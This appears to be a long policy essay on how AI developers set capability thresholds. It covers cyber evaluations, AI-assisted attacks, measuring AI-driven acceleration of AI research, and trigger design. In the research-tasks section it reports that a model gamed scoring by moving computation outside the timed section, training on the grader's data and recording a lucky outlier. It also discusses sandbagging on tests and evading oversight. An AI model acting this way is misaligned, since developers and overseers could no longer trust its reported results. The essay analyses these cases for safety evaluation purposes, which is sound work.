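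GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on this network is probably above 78 per cent. But the institute ran all 12 attempts on the same network, so the result is weak evidence of how many other companies the model could break into. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

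The low cost may be more worrying than the success rate. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. If a model at that price succeeded against only 2 per cent of real companies, a criminal with $5,000 could attack 100 of them and would have an 87 per cent chance of getting into at least one. A developer that looked only at the success rate might think the model was nearly harmless.

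### The attacks people have recorded

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to run an espionage campaign. *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks* (Adamski, Joyce and Ames, 2025) describes the group as using AI autonomously across nearly all stages of the campaign. The disclosure came three months before OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, so attackers were already automating serious operations with models that no developer had rated that dangerous.

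Anthropic later compared the campaign with other misuse of its models. The campaign stood out for its scaffolding, the software and tools that the attackers had built around the model so that it could link the stages of an attack by itself. The attackers did not use an unusual number of techniques. A developer that tests a model with simpler scaffolding may therefore underestimate what a skilled group can do with it.

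Most misuse was less ambitious. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make malware or other attack tools.

For much of 2026, recorded attacks did not rise nearly as fast as scores. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates in September, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, but experts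 had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Up to that point, better models seemed to have helped the people fixing software at least as much as the people attacking it.

Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using automated tools that security professionals had designed to test their own defences. They paired these tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, against the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

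The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The two November reports may both be right, since the first concerned whether exploitation had kept pace with the surge in newly discovered flaws and the second concerned attacks that used AI, mostly against old weaknesses. Incident data also has large gaps. The security company Sophos (2026) points out that investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so the true number of such attacks is probably higher than recorded. A skilled state group quietly using a leading model would be among the hardest attackers to detect, so the lack of recorded attacks of that kind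 is only weak evidence that none took place.

### Attackers don't need the strongest model

A developer usually applies its trigger to its newest and most capable model. The attackers in autumn 2026 did not need that model, because they exploited forgotten passwords and unprotected systems that a weaker model could find.

Open models are also catching up. In 2025, they were six to ten months behind the leading models in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. By August 2026, they matched the leading models of four months earlier at much lower cost, according to The Decoder. The institute cautions that open models may not repeat the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Only the best closed models could complete it in the spring, but NIST,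 the US standards agency, later found that Kimi K3, an open model, did so in one of ten attempts. The most reliable closed models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's low success rate is less of an obstacle for an attacker, who can run the model repeatedly.

Developers therefore can't prevent these attacks by watching only their own new releases. A company that checks a trigger only once, at release, will also miss later changes. A model becomes more dangerous as its price falls and attackers build better scaffolding, and nobody can withdraw it if its weights are public. AI agents have also reached outside systems during testing, so a check at release can come too late.

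Restrictions on the strongest models are still worthwhile. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of OpenAI's tasks on writing demonstration attacks with its ordinary safeguards, and 92 per cent in Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders. The model's ability is about the same in both versions, but most attackers can use only the first unless they get around the safeguards or take over an approved account. Some may be using weaker open models because the stronger ones refuse their requests.

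The gap between closed and open models also gives defenders time to prepare. If open models trail by four to ten months, a high score on a closed model forecasts what criminals will soon be able to download. A company could treat a crossed threshold as a reason to warn software makers and give them early access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, even if its own safeguards worked perfectly.

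### Early warning and actual harm

The case for cyber scores is that they gave warning well before attacks rose. OpenAI announced its precautions in December 2025, about nine months before the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported. Earlier in 2025, the NCSC itself had thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled attackers would still have to take part. That may yet prove right about real attacks. But in December 2026 the NCSC responded to the latest models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, saying that the models' progress changed the risk for all organisations. A developer that had waited for attacks to rise before building safeguards would have started far too late.

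The case against the scores is that the attacks that increased were not the ones the Critical threshold describes. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers catastrophes such as an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaks into the financial system and costs billions. The NCSC mostly saw familiar kinds of break-ins carried out faster. Even a perfect test for Critical abilities would not have predicted these break-ins, because they depended on cheap access to much weaker models and on organisations that had neglected basic security.

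How quickly a company installs security fixes can matter as much as the model attackers use. In a hypothetical case, a company takes 30 days to install a fix, and attackers need 20 days after the fix appears to work out how to exploit the flaw, so the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. But if the company also cuts its own time to five days, the exposure falls to four days, less than before attackers had AI, even though the model's score is the same.

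Defenders may find it harder than attackers to speed up their work. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A company that lets an AI agent change its systems has to deal with any damage the agent causes, whereas an attacker's agent makes its mistakes on someone else's network.

These cases suggest that cyber benchmarks are good at showing what a model can do, but that its abilities are a less reliable guide to the harm it would cause. Better tests could close part of that gap. Stealth looks like a bottleneck for AI attackers. In a set of Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra averaged 100 per cent success in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but only 52 per cent in evading detection. The attacks the NCSC saw were also easy to detect, though it warned that future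 tools might be harder to spot. Most ranges can't measure stealth because they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A range with both would show whether a model can reach its goal before anyone stops it, which matters more to a well-defended company than whether the model gets a perfect score on known flaws.

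## Can a trend in benchmark scores show that AI is speeding up AI research?

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. A better model can speed up this work, so its successor arrives sooner and can speed up the work further. Developers have thresholds for automated research mainly because of this feedback loop.

The feedback loop does not necessarily make progress accelerate. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next generation then takes six months and the one after it three, so three generations take 21 months instead of 36. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the last, because the easy improvements have run out, every generation still takes 12 months, even though AI does more and more of the work.

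Anthropic wants its threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. To check for a doubling, Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The cause of a speedup matters because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying more computing power, neither of which starts a loop.

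### One scale for models and tests

Anthropic introduced a way of measuring the pace in April 2026, in its testing report for Claude Mythos Preview. It adapted the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and added results from its own private tests. The calculation uses item response theory, a technique that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Its basic equation is

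expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability, and exp(*x*) means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent.

A computer estimates the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the known scores. No model has to take every benchmark, because the benchmarks that models have in common put all the models on the same scale. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

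The method works badly for models that are too good for the available tests. With *a* at 0.1, a model 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2 per cent and a model 50 points above it 99.3 per cent, so a large difference in ability barely changes the score. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its place on the scale was very uncertain. The shortage of sufficiently hard benchmarks has continued. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

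### Dividing one slope by another

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the ability of its successive best models over time. It picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before its latest release, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. A simplified example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a new best model appears every two months and normally gains two points, or one point a month, but the newest gains five. With the breakpoint at the model just before it, the index has risen 2.5 points a month, so the ratio is 2.5. Moving the breakpoint back one model lowers the ratio to 1.75, because the average now includes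 a normal two-point gain. Moving it back another model lowers the ratio to 1.5.

Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Its main remaining concern was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look more or less exceptional. A slope ratio also assumes that one point represents the same amount of progress across the scale, which is hard to check at the top.

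One unusually high score can't show whether the pace of progress has changed permanently. After a single jump, later models would stay a fixed distance above the old trend, but after a lasting acceleration the distance would keep growing. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the index and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, both above the trend from before Mythos Preview. The two scores were too close to tell apart. Anthropic saw no further bend in the trend but called the results inconclusive.

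### Was AI the cause?

The 1.86 to 4.3 range was high enough that meeting the threshold depended on whether AI had caused the speedup. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the company's pace of research, though it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from AI. The company considers this its most direct evidence. It is also the hardest evidence for the public to check, because Anthropic keeps the research secret, although it gave outside reviewers more detail. Interviews are a good way to find out who had an important idea, but they can miss small amounts of help spread across many people. If AI saved every engineer a few hours a week, the team might have tried more ideas and found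 the right one sooner, without anyone crediting AI with the discovery.

Anthropic also pointed out that a jump in Mythos Preview's score reflects the work that went into building the model, including any help from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only in its successors' scores. This argument is correct, and anyone can check it, but it also counts against using the index as a trigger. The company couldn't tell from the index whether a new model speeds up research until it had used that model to build the next one.

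Some Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions in its first weeks of internal use. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it looked mainly at claims in the model's favour. Nobody seems to have searched as hard for contributions staff had overlooked, and outsiders can't judge the individual cases.

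The remaining argument starts from an estimate by technical staff that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic took the figure seriously but argued that a gain of that size would less than double the rate of progress. Faster coding does not supply the computing power researchers need to test promising ideas at scale, and extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

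The company estimated that it would need roughly ten times the reported gain to double progress through productivity alone. It did not give its formula, but a common one is

progress multiplier = *U*^*ε*

where *U* is the productivity gain and *ε* is the elasticity, which says how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If a fortyfold gain is needed to double progress, *ε* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain then makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. With *ε* at 0.3 the multiplier would be about 1.5, and at 0.5 it would be exactly 2. The conclusion depends heavily on a number that Anthropic estimated and did not publish.

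### Are people good judges of their own speed?

The fourfold figure also depends on people's impressions of their own work, which can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on large open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20 per cent.

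The developers in the trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had strong scores on coding benchmarks. Those benchmarks tend to use self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The developers had high standards and years of unwritten knowledge about their projects, and they spent time checking and correcting what the models wrote.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR therefore decided to redesign the experiment.

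The 2025 result is thus a poor guide to what models do for developers now, and neither trial tested a model as capable as Mythos Preview. But the gap between developers' beliefs about their speed and their recorded times is still a good reason to distrust surveys. This doesn't necessarily undermine Anthropic's conclusion. If its staff overestimated their gains and the true gain was twofold, the formula with *ε* at 0.19 would give a progress multiplier of only 1.14. A higher elasticity would be a bigger problem for the company's argument.

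The amount of code engineers produce is also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

### Research tasks and gamed scores

Before it had the index, Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks as rule-out tests. Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's highest mark for human performance on nearly all of them. In one task, it made a program for AI chips run 399 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that a person would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The model fell short on a task about writing a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, scoring 77 per cent against a mark of 90. Anthropic stopped using the tasks to decide whether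 a model had crossed the threshold.

Mythos Preview also gamed the scoring in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In a task to speed up language model training, it moved the computation outside the timed section, which then only had to look up the answer. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on that data. Anthropic excluded these runs, and people checked every top score.

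A score inflated in this way looks like research ability, but the same habit would make a model less useful as a researcher. Anthropic describes a case from ordinary work in which Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier as its new best result. Someone who looked only at that number would have wrongly concluded that the extra experiments had made the program faster.

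Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was an even chance that it could after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time. The survey is too small to support a firm conclusion, and replacing an entry-level employee is a lower bar than the current threshold, which concerns the entire research staff.

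Anthropic relied mainly on its daily experience with the model to rule out that it could replace employees. Staff reported that the model had weak judgement, checked its own work poorly and struggled to manage vague, week-long tasks. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, concluded from conversations with employees and observations of their work that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This evidence covers the untidy parts of research that benchmarks leave out, but the company admits that it is hard to show to outsiders.

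An outside test on an unpublished machine-learning problem gave mixed results. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and test the same four on a simplified version. But they also found that Mythos Preview drew overconfident conclusions and did too little to test its hypotheses, and they noted that the problem was unusually easy to check.

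METR (2026) had already questioned this kind of argument in its external review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

### What counts as doubling the pace

Anthropic reworded the threshold twice in 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic said this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, in an update it called minor, the company specified that it meant the rate of improvement.

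Five days later, Anthropic published the fourfold productivity estimate for Mythos Preview. If the threshold referred to productivity, the model would apparently have crossed it. Anthropic had good reason to reject that reading, because a loop depends on the pace of progress, and people can work faster on tasks that contribute little to progress. But it had been using an early version of the model internally since 24 February, so it could already have had some idea of the model's effect on its staff when it settled the threshold's meaning.

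In its July revision, Anthropic considered a harder case, in which progress without AI would have slowed to half its old rate but AI doubles it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The company wants to detect the start of a runaway loop, and a steady trend may continue if slowdowns elsewhere keep offsetting AI's contribution.

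This account of the loop is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the warning. A slowdown may be temporary, for example if it comes from a shortage of computing power. When the shortage ends, the pace in this example would double at once, even though the models were no more capable than the day before. A flat trend also doesn't show that AI is contributing little. Anthropic argued in April that without any overall acceleration, it could be reasonably sure there was none from AI, but the steady case is an exception. The July wording removes this conflict by changing what the threshold covers, so the index can be used to rule out a crossing but not a large contribution from AI.

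### METR looks inside Anthropic

For several months, Anthropic kept concluding that it was below the threshold. In July, it reported that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, but by less than a sustained doubling of overall progress. Most of the benefit was in carrying out engineering work, with less in research judgement. Anthropic published only some of the internal measures behind this conclusion, for competitive reasons.

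In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The measure is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about two" would have been the more informative answer. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

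METR then spent 11 weeks at the company, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

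METR estimated the ratio at 1.9 on Anthropic's own index, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

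A trend drawn from public releases can miss an acceleration that the company itself can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos Preview. That explanation no longer fitted once the company's unreleased models were included.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI alone would not have doubled it. But Anthropic's policy requires only that AI is plausibly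 responsible for a substantial part of a doubling, and 80 per cent would easily satisfy that.

The estimate also casts doubt on Anthropic's assumption in April that AI was unlikely to accelerate progress dramatically before it could replace many senior researchers. In September, Anthropic still judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be much less capable than its human researchers and engineers. If METR is right, AI had by then nearly doubled the company's rate of progress, or more than doubled it, without replacing them.

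Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The published index could show that the pace had probably changed, but attributing the change to AI required access to the company's staff and private data.

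Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the results with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. According to the filing that Zinner quoted, Anthropic reached the same conclusion in November, partly because of what it expected from future models. The policy allows decisions based on expectations, which partly compensates for a backward-looking index.

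The forecasters at the AI Futures Project also changed their minds. On 10 November, they published an update that sharply shortened their forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially.

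## How can benchmark scores and threat models be combined in one trigger?

A developer can screen every model with benchmarks, then give the high scorers a trial designed around a threat model, which tests the steps that limit an attacker. Benchmarks are quick to run, but a high score is weak evidence of danger. The trial gives stronger evidence but can take months, so the developer also has to decide how to treat a flagged model until the trial finishes, and this decision matters more than the accuracy of either test.

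### Microsoft's screen

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) begins by screening models with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. These benchmarks don't measure danger directly, but Microsoft considers general ability the most useful early sign of dangerous ability at present. It plans to switch to more direct tests as they improve. To keep the screening informative, it prefers benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent. It screens models during training, after training and before release, then at least every six months, because new tools and further training can make a model more capable.

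Any model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment based on threat models. Microsoft works out which attackers, scenarios and bottlenecks matter most for each danger. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability, using the resources those attackers would have. The company also considers conditions outside the model and how much the model adds to existing tools, including open models. It then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or low before release, and executives make the final decision. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

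Microsoft still relies on judgement at two points between score and decision. It sets no score at which a model counts as having frontier capabilities, and it defines its ratings with phrases such as "meaningful uplift". It argues that these qualitative levels are more flexible while the science of risk assessment is young.

A general screen can also miss a specialised model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar shortcut, in which developers skip further tests for models trained with little computing power. It makes an exception for models with specialised abilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

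### Alert thresholds and tracked levels at Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead starts from a threat model, defining each Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. Google sets an alert threshold just below each level, and this threshold can draw on test results, expert opinion and other evidence. An alert means that a model might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment.

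How far below the critical level the alert should be depends on the pace of progress:

minimum gap = points gained per month × months between assessments

Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80, scores rise by two points a month, and full assessments are six months apart. The alert threshold should be no higher than 68. If progress doubles to four points a month, the company has to lower the threshold to 56 or run assessments every three months. Google says it may do either. Knowing which score corresponds to the critical level is the hard part.

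When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. But if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Changing it is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, since every new model would otherwise reach the threshold. But a company could also change a threshold because it found the alert inconvenient. If Google published the score, the old and new thresholds and its reasons, outsiders could judge whether the change was justified.

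In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. According to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), they should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. Tracked levels and alert thresholds both lie below critical levels, but reaching an alert threshold indicates that a worse ability may be coming, whereas a model at a tracked level is already a concern. Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing such a model widely. For a model at a critical level, it must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

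One tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and use details of its own circumstances. A model reaches the second level if Google cannot rule out that, without extra safeguards, it could significantly undermine human control. Uncertainty is therefore enough to trigger a response, as it was for Claude Opus 4 under Anthropic's old policy.

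*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI researcher, welcomes the earlier levels but criticises their definitions. Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model has reached the stealth level. Until it does, the new levels give its staff more chances to act early, but outsiders have little basis for predicting when staff will act.

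### A screen and a trial in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows what a second test adds. The rule-out test from the earlier example serves as the screen, flagging 98 of 100 dangerous models and 540 of 900 harmless ones. All 638 then go through a trial that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of harmless ones.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
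|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged by the screen | 2 | 360 | 0.6% |
| Flagged by the screen, before the trial | 98 | 540 | 15% |
| Flagged by the screen, then cleared by the trial | 20 | 486 | 4% |
| Flagged by both | 78 | 54 | 59% |

The screen misses 2 dangerous models and the trial misses about 20 more, for a total of about 22. Running the trial on all 1,000 models without the screen would miss 20 dangerous models but raise 90 false alarms instead of 54. Screening first therefore saves 362 expensive trials and avoids 36 false alarms, but misses about two more dangerous models.

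These figures assume that the two tests err independently, which is unlikely to be quite true. A harmless model that knows a lot of biology might do well on both. In the worst case, the screen flags every harmless model that the trial would flag, and there are still 90 false alarms. It is more worrying if something makes both tests miss dangerous models. If ten of the dangerous models deliberately underperform on both tests and the other 90 behave as before, about 29 dangerous models get through.

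### What happens while the trial runs?

Suppose the trial takes six months. If the developer releases the models and adds safeguards only after the trial, all 98 flagged dangerous models run without safeguards in the meantime. If it adds safeguards as soon as the screen flags a model, all 98 have them from the start, but 540 harmless models also get safeguards they don't need, which burden their users. A better trial wouldn't make up for releasing the models without safeguards, because even a perfect trial would catch only 20 more dangerous models, six months late.

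Under the earlier assumptions, safeguards are justified above a 1 per cent chance of danger and a long pause above 40 per cent. A flag from the screen alone is enough to justify safeguards but not a pause. If the trial also flags the model, the chance of danger rises to 59 per cent, which justifies the pause.

A model that the trial clears still has a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the developer should keep its safeguards in place. With these numbers, the developer can use the trial to decide whether to pause, but not whether to remove safeguards. To lower a cleared model's chance of being dangerous to 1 per cent, the trial would have to catch about 95 per cent of dangerous models instead of 80.

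A developer could also hold back every flagged model until it has the results. This is practical for bottleneck tests that take a week or two, but much less so for a study like Active Site's laboratory trial, whose results came out about six months after it ended. The Frontier Model Forum describes a compromise in which developers add safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result, then finish the assessment during a limited release.

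Some risks arise before release. The Forum notes that a model able to act autonomously or deceive its testers could cause trouble inside the company, and that a state might steal a model during training. Safeguards against misuse by customers don't address either risk. The screen therefore has to run during training, and a flag should immediately lead to better security and closer monitoring. Microsoft applies baseline security from the screening stage, before the deeper assessment.

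### Limits based on a risk tolerance

A company can also base its trigger on how much risk it will accept. Banks and other businesses use key risk indicators, measurements that tend to change before losses occur. They set a limit for each indicator in advance and act when the measurement passes it.

In the earlier example of a five-stage attack, the developer would tolerate another $300 million of expected harm a year, so the success rate at the bottleneck could rise from 10 to 20 per cent if nothing else changed. The key risk indicator would be the share of novices who complete a safe task of similar difficulty with the model's help, and its limit would be 20 per cent.

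The developer can use the same calculation to set a target for its safeguards. If half of the novices succeed, expected harm without safeguards would rise by $1.2 billion a year, four times what the developer will accept. Safeguards would have to deny the model's help to at least three in four attackers, assuming that those who get around them are no more skilled than the rest. The developer could estimate the share its safeguards stop by paying people to try to defeat them.

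A benchmark can serve as an earlier indicator if the developer knows roughly which score corresponds to a 20 per cent success rate. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using realistic trials to calibrate quicker tests in this way, but there are not yet enough laboratory trials in biology to do so.

A stated tolerance would make a company's decisions easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, found commitments so vague that outsiders could not easily predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had done what it promised. But a limit of 20 per cent is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, including the number of attackers and the damage each might do. A developer should publish those estimates with the limit and recalculate it when they change.

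### Warning levels for single bottlenecks

Nobody can ethically test the whole process that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers, so a developer can more easily justify finding that a model has not crossed the threshold than that it has. The developer could keep CB-2 as its red line and add warning levels below it. Each level would depend on one bottleneck and a result the developer can measure, such as how long biologists take to finish a plan with the model or how many of the model's errors an expert has to correct.

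In Anthropic's protocol trial, for example, biologists using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. Suppose Anthropic had promised in advance to block more kinds of biological research if the average fell below five, and to strengthen its security if it fell below three. The trial would then have triggered the wider blocking, which Anthropic later chose to introduce with Claude Fable 5. With warning levels like these, a company has to act on partial evidence or explain why it won't.

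Anthropic accepts a version of this idea for automated AI research. It writes in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more measurable thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards, but it had not set any as of July 2026.

More warning levels would also produce more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 10 per cent chance of reaching each of eight levels, and the tests' errors are independent, it has a 57 per cent chance of reaching at least one. The response to a single warning should therefore require fairly little effort, with more demanding measures reserved for several warnings together.

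Developers may also choose the wrong bottlenecks or test them too narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum notes that one model might be good at ideas and bad at practical details, while another has the opposite strengths. Each would fail a test on its own, but an attacker could use both. A developer can check for this by letting testers use other companies' models alongside its own.

### Should a company bind itself in advance?

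A number fixed in advance is hard to explain away, but it can soon go out of date. Magic's pass mark on a programming benchmark lost most of its meaning within about six months. A company that instead writes a case from all its evidence can consider new tests and threats, but it can also keep looking for arguments until one supports the release it already wanted.

Anthropic has moved steadily towards written cases. In 2024, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. In February 2026, it also stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models would need, an approach it now calls "overly rigid". Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months that sets out the threats, the evidence, the safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. Its board and oversight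 trust must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

Anthropic's main defence is that one company's promises can backfire. If Anthropic paused alone, it says, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence over safety. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

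Williams and Freund add that the old commitment was weaker than many people thought, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think keeping the pause commitment would have left the company to choose between falling behind and using the clause, and would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk. They would rather it admitted this openly. They also value the risk reports because no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

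Critics reply that a safety policy should sometimes force a company to do what it would rather not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the old levels did this, because Anthropic had to keep a burdensome promise or admit that it had broken it. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a strong argument and decides for itself whether it has. Mowshowitz doubts that this would stop a release that really mattered to the company, and points out that nothing in the policy blocks a release automatically. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding equivalent transparency.

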